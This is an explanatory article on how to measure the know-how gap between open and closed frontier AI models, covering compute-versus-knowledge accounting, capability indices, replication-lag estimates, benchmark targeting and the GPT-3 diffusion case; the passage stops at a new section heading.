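# How to measure the knowledge gap between open training recipes and closed frontier AI models

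## What is the knowledge gap, and what must a measurement separate?

The knowledge gap is the part of closed AI models' advantage that comes from knowing how to train a model rather than from having more computing power. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to the most capable language models and disclose little about how they built them. Other developers let anyone download their finished models, and a few research institutes publish almost everything, including training data. The best closed models score higher than the best open ones available at the same time. It is harder to tell how much of that lead would disappear if everyone knew what the closed developers know, because the companies with the most know-how also tend to have the most computing power, and outsiders see only the combined result.

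Several groups want the knowledge gap measured. Governments that restrict exports of AI chips need to know whether the lead comes mostly from computing power, in which case denying chips preserves it, or mostly from know-how, in which case guarding training secrets matters more. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, lists ways such secrets escape: researchers gossip or change employers, and rival teams reconstruct methods from public information. The gap also matters to people who forecast how fast dangerous abilities spread. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Safety researchers often need to inspect a model's weights or training data, which closed developers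 do not share. The Allen Institute for AI says in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) that it publishes models in full to make this kind of understanding possible. But results from open models apply to closed ones only to the extent that both kinds of developer train in similar ways.

### How developers make a model, and what a recipe contains

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by training. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the training of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters.

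Its training began with pre-training, in which the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, much of it machine-generated. Pre-training uses most of the computing power, so the team made its main choices beforehand with small experiments. They fitted a rule for the learning rate, the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights, and chose the data mixture by predicting the test scores each mixture would give at full scale. A shorter stage, mid-training, continued next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens, selected more carefully, and increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

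Post-training then teaches a text predictor to carry out tasks. One technique is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task in an environment such as a software sandbox or a search engine, a verifier scores the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever succeeded. The K2 Team trained five specialist models this way, merged their weights into one model, and fine-tuned it to fix the remaining weaknesses.

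A recipe is the written description of a model's data, architecture (the layout of the network), settings and order of training stages. Many of its details are small discoveries that theory would not have supplied. When the K2 Team applied their mathematics training to a late version of their smallest model, the variety of its outputs collapsed, so they alternated mathematics with coding. For two of the other models, they found that a coding specialist performed better if it started from a version already trained on mathematics. Another developer would have to read or hear about these findings, or pay for the failed runs needed to discover them.

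The knowledge gap concerns the cost of arriving at a recipe, and the price of a finished training run leaves out most of that cost. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The paper adds that this time largely reflects applying the team's best recipe and does not cover research ideas that could have lengthened the schedule considerably.

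The parts of a training recipe are also hard to separate. Raffel (2025), in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, divides the work among specialists in architecture, pre-training data, post-training, engineering and prompt writing, but doubts that the division holds. For instance, how one should filter pre-training data may depend on which behaviours post-training is meant to bring out. Prompt writing also complicates measurement, because better instructions and better-chosen documents in the prompt improve results without changing the weights. A closed product can therefore outscore an open model for reasons unrelated to training.

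### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model is one whose developer does not release the weights, so that outsiders use it only through a product or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a current example. It led the closed field on 3 December 2026 with 368 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models of different dates, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

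An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, regardless of what its developer discloses about data and training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest score among open-weight models in Raschka's comparison, with 337 points. Moonshot put the model's weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

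A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The K2 Team released K2-Horizon this way, with 380 checkpoints, 17 code repositories, 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data and the logs of 58 training runs. For the later training stages, they supply the programs that regenerate the data.

Many releases fall between these types, so Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* recommends treating openness as a gradient, layer by layer. For example, the developers of DR Tulu, a system that does research by searching the web, published their full training pipeline for the search agent. But *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that they started from an open-weight model whose pre-training data and recipe are not fully available.

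Open-weight developers keep secrets too. The K2 Team observe that developers rarely release the data, intermediate states and decisions behind capable open-weight models. Ettinger and colleagues found that the leading open methods for reinforcement learning all started from models with undisclosed pre-training or mid-training data, so researchers cannot rule out that this data included the test questions.

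Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro from its earlier model K3 by altering some of the layers and adding large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. On Agent Arena, which ranks models using real users' sessions, the net improvement over an average model rose from 0.9% for K3 to 5.1% for K3.1 Pro. Anyone can download the new weights, but they do not contain the tasks, scoring programs or settings used in the extra training.

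Comparing Claude Fable 5.2 with Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore means comparing two companies' private know-how. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed developer gets twice as much out of each unit of computing power as an open-weight developer, who in turn gets three times as much as someone using only published recipes. The gap between closed and open-weight models is then a factor of 2, and the gap between closed models and public knowledge is a factor of 6. Open-weight developers can read everything that is public, so the first gap will normally underestimate the second.

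Using fully open models as the baseline avoids that error but introduces another, because their developers often train on a much smaller scale. Ettinger and colleagues trained a model that scored close to Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size, with about one sixth of the training tokens. Anyone who compared the two scores without adjusting for this difference would mistake the effect of less compute for a weakness in the recipe.

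### An accounting identity

Three quantities help separate these influences. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the training method's efficiency at turning compute into capability. If one method needs three times as much compute as another to reach the same score, the compute-efficiency factor between them is 3.

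Let a closed developer use training compute F₁ with efficiency A₁, and an open developer F₂ with efficiency A₂. Suppose also that the open developer trains partly on text that closed models have produced (distillation, in the broad sense of the word), and that this multiplies its effective compute by D. The ratio of the two effective computes is then

G = (F₁ × A₁) / (F₂ × A₂ × D) = C × K / D

where C = F₁/F₂ is the ratio of training compute and K = A₁/A₂ the ratio of training know-how. K is the quantity wanted, and solving for it gives

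K = G × D / C

With G fixed at 20, round invented values for the other terms give very different answers:

| G (overall ratio) | C (training compute) | D (gain from closed models' outputs) | K (know-how) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 12 |

A K of 1 means that closed developers know nothing useful that open ones don't, and that compute explains the whole lead. A K of 12 means that an open developer would need twelve times the compute to make up for what it does not know. The same observed lead is compatible with either value. The table also shows that two common shortcuts make K too small. One is leaving out D, which gives open developers credit for know-how they borrowed in the form of outputs. The other is overestimating C.

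The terms have to be ratios because only one-sided advantages affect the gap. As Epoch AI points out, if both sides benefit equally from the same method, a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold. Epoch AI names three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. The first two change K and the third changes D.

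C is hard to measure because it covers only the compute that went into the model under comparison, while AI laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, but that ratio compares whole company budgets. The experiments belong under K in the identity, because they are how a company finds out what works. A country that limits a rival's chips may therefore be indirectly limiting its know-how. Even for single models, outsiders often have to guess. Epoch AI calls its own compute figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, a "speculative guesstimate".

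K is not constant either, because some inventions save proportionally more compute at larger compute scales. Epoch AI gives the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, as an example. A know-how ratio measured on small models may therefore understate the ratio at the frontier, and an estimate of K means little without the scale at which it holds.

### Turning test scores into a ratio

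No test measures effective compute directly, so G must be estimated from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark works poorly over long periods because good models eventually get nearly everything right, and their scores become too similar to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one score per model.

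Epoch AI borrows the method from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between pupils who sat different exams. Writing θ for a model's capability, δ for a benchmark's difficulty and α for the benchmark's slope, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how sharply the score changes around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A statistical procedure estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of known results. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

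Compute enters nowhere in this calculation. That is a merit for the present purpose, since an index with compute built in could hardly help to separate compute from know-how. It also means that a gap in ECI points is not yet a G. The conversion needs a further number, s, the points that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds. If that number is stable over the range in question, a gap of Δ points corresponds to

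G = 10^(Δ/s)

If the gap were 13 points, G would be about 20 with s = 10, but 10 with s = 13. A modest disagreement about s would therefore halve both G and K. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the same framework to estimate how fast training methods improve, which requires this kind of link between capability and compute.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the index is like IQ in that modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals, so a step from 115 to 130 need not equal one from 85 to 100. The value of s may therefore differ between the region where open models sit and the region where closed ones do. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four, arguing that scores carry more than one dimension. If an open model matches a closed one at coding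 but trails it in factual knowledge, no single G describes both skills. Epoch AI's plain-language account of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes that a single number oversimplifies. The index is still the most convenient common scale for models tested on different benchmarks, and it seems good enough for measuring G as an average over many skills.

Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If so, measuring only released models underestimates G, whatever the scale.

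### What each approach observes

Only expert judgement aims at K directly. The other approaches observe a different term, a combination of terms, or a part of K:

- Replication lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open model reaching it, observes G, in months instead of as a ratio.
- Comparison at equal training compute sets C to 1 and observes K/D, in the form of a capability residual: the performance difference that remains after training compute is accounted for.
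- Ablations, experiments that remove or swap one component of a recipe to measure its effect, observe the efficiency that public methods supply, which is the open side of K.
- Reproductions, in which outsiders follow a published recipe and compare results, observe the part of K that consists of omitted details and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written descriptions do not convey.
- Experiments that train one model on another's outputs observe D.
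- Transparency scores count what developers disclose about their models. They observe none of the four terms, though they indicate which ingredients of K are out of public view.
- Expert judgement gives K as an opinion, from people who may have seen only one side of the ratio.

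## How long do open developers take to match closed models?

In 2026, published estimates of replication lag ranged from about two months to about ten. Nearly all of them concern open-weight models, and someone working only from public recipes would presumably take longer. The estimates differ mainly because researchers use different benchmarks and different standards for what counts as catching up.

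### Averaging the lag day by day

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. It repeated the same calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those available on that day.
2. Look back through the models that led the index on earlier dates, and find the latest date on which the leader was not significantly better than this open model.
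3. Count the days that have passed since then.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). If Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to pass K2.6's score, and we ignore statistical significance, K2.6 was 153 days behind on the day of its release. By 28 May, with no better open model available, the lag had grown to 191 days. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when someone releases a better open model. Measuring it only on release days therefore captures its lowest points, whereas Epoch AI's average includes the time between releases.

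Accounting for statistical significance makes a large difference to the result. Benchmark scores contain random error, so Epoch AI used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. It repeatedly drew a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, with some results repeated and others left out. Each time, it recalculated the whole index and noted which of two models came out ahead. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the repetitions.

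Under this rule, an open model can count as having caught up while its best estimate is still below the closed model's. If K2.6 had beaten Gemini 3 Pro and the other closed models of late 2025 in one repetition out of ten, it would have counted as their equal. Its lag would then have been measured from 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released the next leader, GPT-5.3 Codex. On K2.6's release day, the lag would have been 74 days instead of 153, with no change in any score.

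Epoch AI reports that the average lag rises from four months to six if the open model's point estimate must be higher than the closed model's. Six months seems the better central estimate, because the 5% rule counts uncertainty in the open model's favor, and uncertainty is greater when a model has few benchmark results. A poorly tested open model can therefore be counted as catching up sooner than a well-tested one of the same ability.

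In the same data, the capability gap averages 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, which also fits a six-month lag better than a four-month one.

An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, in October 2025, put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and the capability gap at 7 points. That estimate averaged over capability levels instead of days. Because the method changed and the interval is wide, the two estimates are weak evidence that the lag grew. The October analysis also found that the lag varied widely around the average. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model at the time, and stayed level until OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem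 at length before answering.

### Timing each threshold

A second method uses one benchmark at a time instead of a combined index. It measures the time between the first closed model reaching a certain score, say 45%, and the first open model reaching the same score. With thresholds every five percentage points, a single benchmark can provide several lags.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and it was the first model to cross several thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, crossed several of the same thresholds on its release on 20 January 2025. The lag for each of those crossings is 130 days, or 4.3 months. If the same two models set the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair is counted only once. A crossing is excluded if an important model was never tested on the benchmark and would probably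 have crossed the threshold first, which is a matter of judgement.

This method gave a 2026 lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and 8 to 10 months on private ones. These figures are based on 17 benchmarks and about 110 usable crossings.

The measured lag behind o1-preview also depends heavily on the benchmark. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* applies the threshold method to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code. R1 did not catch up with OpenAI's reasoning models on those tasks, and no other open model had done so eleven months after o1-preview. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) averages several reasoning benchmarks and finds that open models closed the gap after 8.5 months, with an updated R1. Estimates of the lag behind o1-preview are therefore 4.3 months,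 8.5 months and more than 11 months.

### Gaps that are still open

The WeirdML result raises the question of how to treat a gap that nobody has closed yet, which depends on the kind of lag being measured. Backward-looking lag is how far back one must go to find a closed model no better than today's best open one. Forward-looking lag is how long open developers will take to match today's best closed model. Policymakers who want to know when a new capability will spread need the forward-looking lag, but only the backward-looking one can be measured before open developers catch up.

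Averaging only the completed gaps makes the forward-looking lag too short, because it leaves out closed models that no open model has matched yet. In August 2025, for example, o1-preview was still unmatched on WeirdML, so its gap could only be given as at least eleven months. Threshold studies can avoid this error by dating each gap to the release of the open model that closed it, which makes the result a backward-looking lag.

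A backward-looking estimate of the lag is slow to reflect a sudden advance by closed developers. Two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had observed. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI warns that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

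### Why private benchmarks give longer lags

Benchmark targeting means training a model in ways that raise its scores on known tests more than its general ability. Cloutier and colleagues say an easy way to do this is to build many reinforcement-learning environments that closely resemble the tasks in a public benchmark. Developers can also leave test questions in the training data, deliberately or by accident. Targeting hardly affects the measured lag if open and closed developers do it equally, but it makes the lag on public benchmarks look too short if open developers do it more. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that they do, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and warns that its own estimate may therefore be too low.

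The clearest evidence on a single model comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it comparable to GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

CAISI calculated this with a simpler variant of the ECI that rates individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and gives them all the same slope. It estimated the models' capabilities and the tasks' difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five domains. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the odds for GPT-5.5 were about 14 times as high. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it could not have picked them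 to make DeepSeek look bad.

Some of the individual results, in per cent, show where the difference arises:

| Benchmark | Access | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | public | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | public | 71 | 46 | 32 |
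| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matches or nearly matches Claude Opus 4.6 on the first three benchmarks and trails it by 14 to 17 points on the rest. Both private tests are in the second group, as one would expect if DeepSeek had targeted public benchmarks. But the hacking puzzles are public and also show a large gap. Every model scores above 90% on the mathematics test, which leaves little room for a difference. Some of what looks like targeting may be due to private tests being newer and harder.

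CAISI found a similar discrepancy two months later with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and was significantly below even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI wrote PortBench and kept it private, so Z.ai is very unlikely to have trained on it.

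Private tests have weaknesses as well. OpenAI has had access to much of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and ARC-AGI's semi-private puzzles have passed through the closed developers' APIs. If this helped closed models, they would have crossed thresholds too early, making the measured lag too long. Open developers' targeting of benchmarks still probably explains a good part of the difference between a lag of 4 to 6 months and one of 8 to 10, though nobody has separated its effect from that of test difficulty.

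The lag may be even longer on real work. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model of July 2026, could score higher than Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 on their composite of public benchmarks, but they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attributed this partly to the software around the model, which a comparison of training methods should exclude.

### Hidden models, release dates and hosting

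Researchers usually measure lag between public releases, but a closed developer may have had a capability for months before selling access to it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, as they assume, 114 days passed before the related Claude Fable 5 came out. Adding 114 days to a four-month lag would nearly double it. The correction should be smaller in practice, because open developers also take time to release a trained model, and only the difference between the two delays matters. Epoch AI points out that closed developers also withhold some models altogether, for safety or commercial reasons. Delaying and withholding releases both make the measured lag shorter than the lag in what developers can build.

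The end date is also open to interpretation, because some companies announce an open-weight model, or offer it through an API, well before they publish the weights. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), the research firm RedMonk found that this delay has been growing and that the reasons for it have shifted from safety reviews to commercial considerations. The announcement is arguably the right date for a study of know-how, since the developer has by then shown that it can train the model. In a study of misuse, the date the weights are published matters more, and using the announcement date makes the lag too short.

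Hosting biases the lag in the other direction, causing an overestimate, mostly on private tests. Private benchmarks are only useful while they stay private, so the people who run them often avoid sending questions to a Chinese developer's own API. They instead use outside companies that host the open weights, and small faults in those companies' software can lower a model's scores. Closed models run on their developers' own systems, so these faults don't affect them.

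This cannot explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it controlled. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check the set-up. AISI did rely on outside hosts, and made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models. It says it probably underestimated them slightly.

Uneven testing can also make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and if a benchmark's operators test more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to have one. Missing results for open models have a similar effect. In October 2025, Epoch AI didn't have enough scores to rate some of the newest open models, and it warned that the gap at that time probably looked larger than it was.

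### Lag in cybersecurity and other single domains

Researchers have measured lag most thoroughly in cybersecurity, where it is the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed models. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in this field, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

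The two ends of the range come from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second was a simulated company network in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack in the main example has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second result, since it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

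Two other groups found lags within AISI's range. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete, and found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The task length for the best models had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the lag implies that open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed ones could. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity-only version of the ECI, scored where closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier.

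Here too, developers' own figures gave a different impression from independent tests. GLM-5.3 showed no lag on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, where it beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Kimi K3 did less well when the British and American institutes tested it. Those results were in line with AISI's earlier estimate, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

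There is less evidence outside cybersecurity. In September 2026, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind closed ones on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The estimate is rough because the test uses only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, but it suggests that a lag of about half a year is not limited to cybersecurity.

### One model, seven lags

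Many groups tested GLM-5.2, so comparing their results shows how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest independent estimate. It uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, and counts back from GLM-5.2 to the first closed model that scored at least as high. Where a source names only the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched, the lag given below is the time between the two models' release dates.

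| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, by Z.ai's own account | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Software-agent benchmarks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
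| All CAISI domains (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

The lag is shortest by the developer's claim and longest on the long autonomous attack. The spread is even wider for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 2.2 months in yaroslavvb's analysis to 8 months in CAISI's. These lags are all measured on the day of release, so an average over time would be higher.

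Six to eight months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag in general capability in mid-2026. It is consistent with Epoch AI's result under its stricter standard and with CAISI's two evaluations, and it lies between the threshold results for public and private benchmarks. Estimates of two to four months come mostly from public benchmarks or from a lenient definition of catching up, and are better read as lower bounds.

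### Is the lag shrinking?

Whether open developers' lag behind closed models appears to be shrinking or growing depends heavily on the starting point. Yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. The threshold method puts the shortest lag around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and shows it rising since then on both public and private benchmarks. These opposite trends start from models that DeepSeek released within a month of each other.

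Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and claim that open developers matched the first closed model of each era in about half the time they had needed in the previous one. It took them 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the current era of software agents, measured from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6. But GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released within weeks of Opus 4.5, scored higher on the same benchmarks, and open developers needed six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the time no longer halves. Three eras are also very few for establishing a trend.

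The newest estimates range from about three to six months. In September 2026 Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 3 December Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and another open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and closed developers make it harder to train on their models' outputs. Nobody has yet confirmed this projection by testing models.

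In the same article, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, a difference of 18 points. In June the best closed and open models were 9 points apart, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its benchmarks, so we cannot conclude that the gap has doubled. A wide gap in scores is also consistent with Raschka's 93 days, because closed developers who improve quickly can build a large lead in three months.

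## How much of the delay is compute, and how much is finding out how?

Open developers may lag a closed developer by six months because they spend that time working out what it did, or because they work it out within days and then wait for chips. Only the first delay reflects a knowledge gap, and release dates alone are not enough to tell which occurred.

Before a follower can match a leader, it has to obtain enough compute, discover a method that works, run the training and decide to release the result. Some of these stages overlap, so one cannot simply add up their lengths. Take an invented developer that waits 6 months for chips, needs 5 months to discover the method, trains for 3 months and takes 1 month to release. If it works on the method while it waits for the chips, the lag is

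max(6, 5) + 3 + 1 = 10 months

rather than 15. Had the leader published its whole method, the developer would have saved nothing, because the chips would still have arrived in month 6. Having the chips at once would have saved only 1 month, because the developer would have had no method until month 5. Having both would have saved 6 months. There is therefore no single answer to how many of the ten months are due to compute.

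The stages also affect each other's length. A shortage of chips slows the experiments, and a more efficient method lets a developer start training with fewer chips.

Closed rivals with plenty of compute can serve as a comparison group. When OpenAI makes an advance, a company such as Google also has to discover the method, train a model and decide to release it, but it should spend little time waiting for chips. Its delay sets an upper limit on how long it took to discover the method, and any further delay by open developers may come from waiting for compute. But the further delay can be much shorter than the wait itself. In the invented example, the open developer waited six months for chips but took only one month longer than a closed rival, which would take 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 months.

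Three of OpenAI's advances give the following delays, in months:

| OpenAI model | Closed follower | Delay | Open follower | Delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Gopher | 7 | OPT-175B | 20 to 23 | 13 to 16 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus | 11 to 12 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 4 to 5 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.4 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | −1.1 |

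At face value, the wait for compute shrank from more than a year to nothing. The details of each episode make that reading doubtful.

### GPT-3 and the decision to try

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, traces how other developers came to have similar models, using case studies of nine models and exchanges with about 30 experts. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, 7 months after GPT-3's publication. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 and share the result, came after 23 months. Researchers had to apply for its weights, and it only just met Cottier's standard for a replication, which allows a 2% difference on the same benchmarks.

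The two delays are not quite comparable, because the 7 months end when DeepMind finished training Gopher and the 23 months end when Meta published OPT-175B. Meta finished training in January 2022, about 20 months after GPT-3, so the difference is about 13 months if both delays are measured to the end of training. DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3, so the difference is only 4 months if both are measured to publication. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held its paper back for nine months, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

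Cottier concludes that access to compute was the main obstacle for developers, followed by expertise. Every GPT-3-like model he found came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital or from a partnership with one. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 on donated compute but ended up with a 20-billion-parameter model trained with about 30% of GPT-3's compute.

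Compute can hardly have held Meta back in the same way. Rethink Priorities puts the cost of the final training run at about $12 million for OpenAI and $1.7 million for Meta. Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, could account for most of that fall. With experiments and failed runs, the totals come to $49 million and $6 million. Cottier got these totals by assuming that a whole project costs two to five times as much as its final run, so they don't show whether Meta spent less on finding out how to build the model. Six million dollars was a small sum for Meta, and the project took only 78 days, including 33 days of training. Meta was apparently not trying to match GPT-3 for most of the roughly 600 days between GPT-3's publication and the end of that training.

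The breakdown of the delay should therefore include the time before anyone decides to try, which affects closed rivals too. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with its model PaLM, although it already had access to the necessary chips, engineers and data. Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google had lacked the insight that larger language models would be so useful and that the gains from scaling were so predictable. Measured against Google instead of DeepMind, Meta's extra delay shrinks from 13 months to 2. AI21 Labs, a startup that had raised about $34.5 million, trained a model similar to GPT-3 in about a year, so a determined company with modest means could be faster than Google.

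Missing technical details delayed followers comparatively little. By Cottier's estimates, the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks, and the lack of a ready-made dataset delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. He estimates that publishing all the settings of a model like GPT-3 saves a replicator 8% of the total compute cost, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. But OpenAI had described GPT-3's architecture and settings in its paper, so these estimates are weak evidence of how much time and compute followers need to work out such details when a developer publishes nothing.

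Cottier also gives a rough exchange rate between know-how and compute. With a total compute budget of $2 million, only the three to seven strongest laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022. With $10 million, four people with two years of collective experience could have done it. A more extreme worked example, comparing budgets of $1 million and $10 million, shows where the difference comes from:

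| | Strongest team | Less experienced team | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chips' theoretical speed achieved | 50% | 30% | × 1.7 |
| Total compute as a multiple of the final run | 2 | 5 | × 2.5 |
| Price of compute relative to on-demand rental | 30% | 63% | × 2.1 |

The first two rows reflect skill and together raise the cost about fourfold, while the third reflects hardware ownership. These are Cottier's guesses about typical teams, and he is only 70% confident that the implications are roughly right. If they are, a less experienced team would have needed about four times the compute, even for a model whose recipe was largely public.

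### GPT-4 and two ways to catch up

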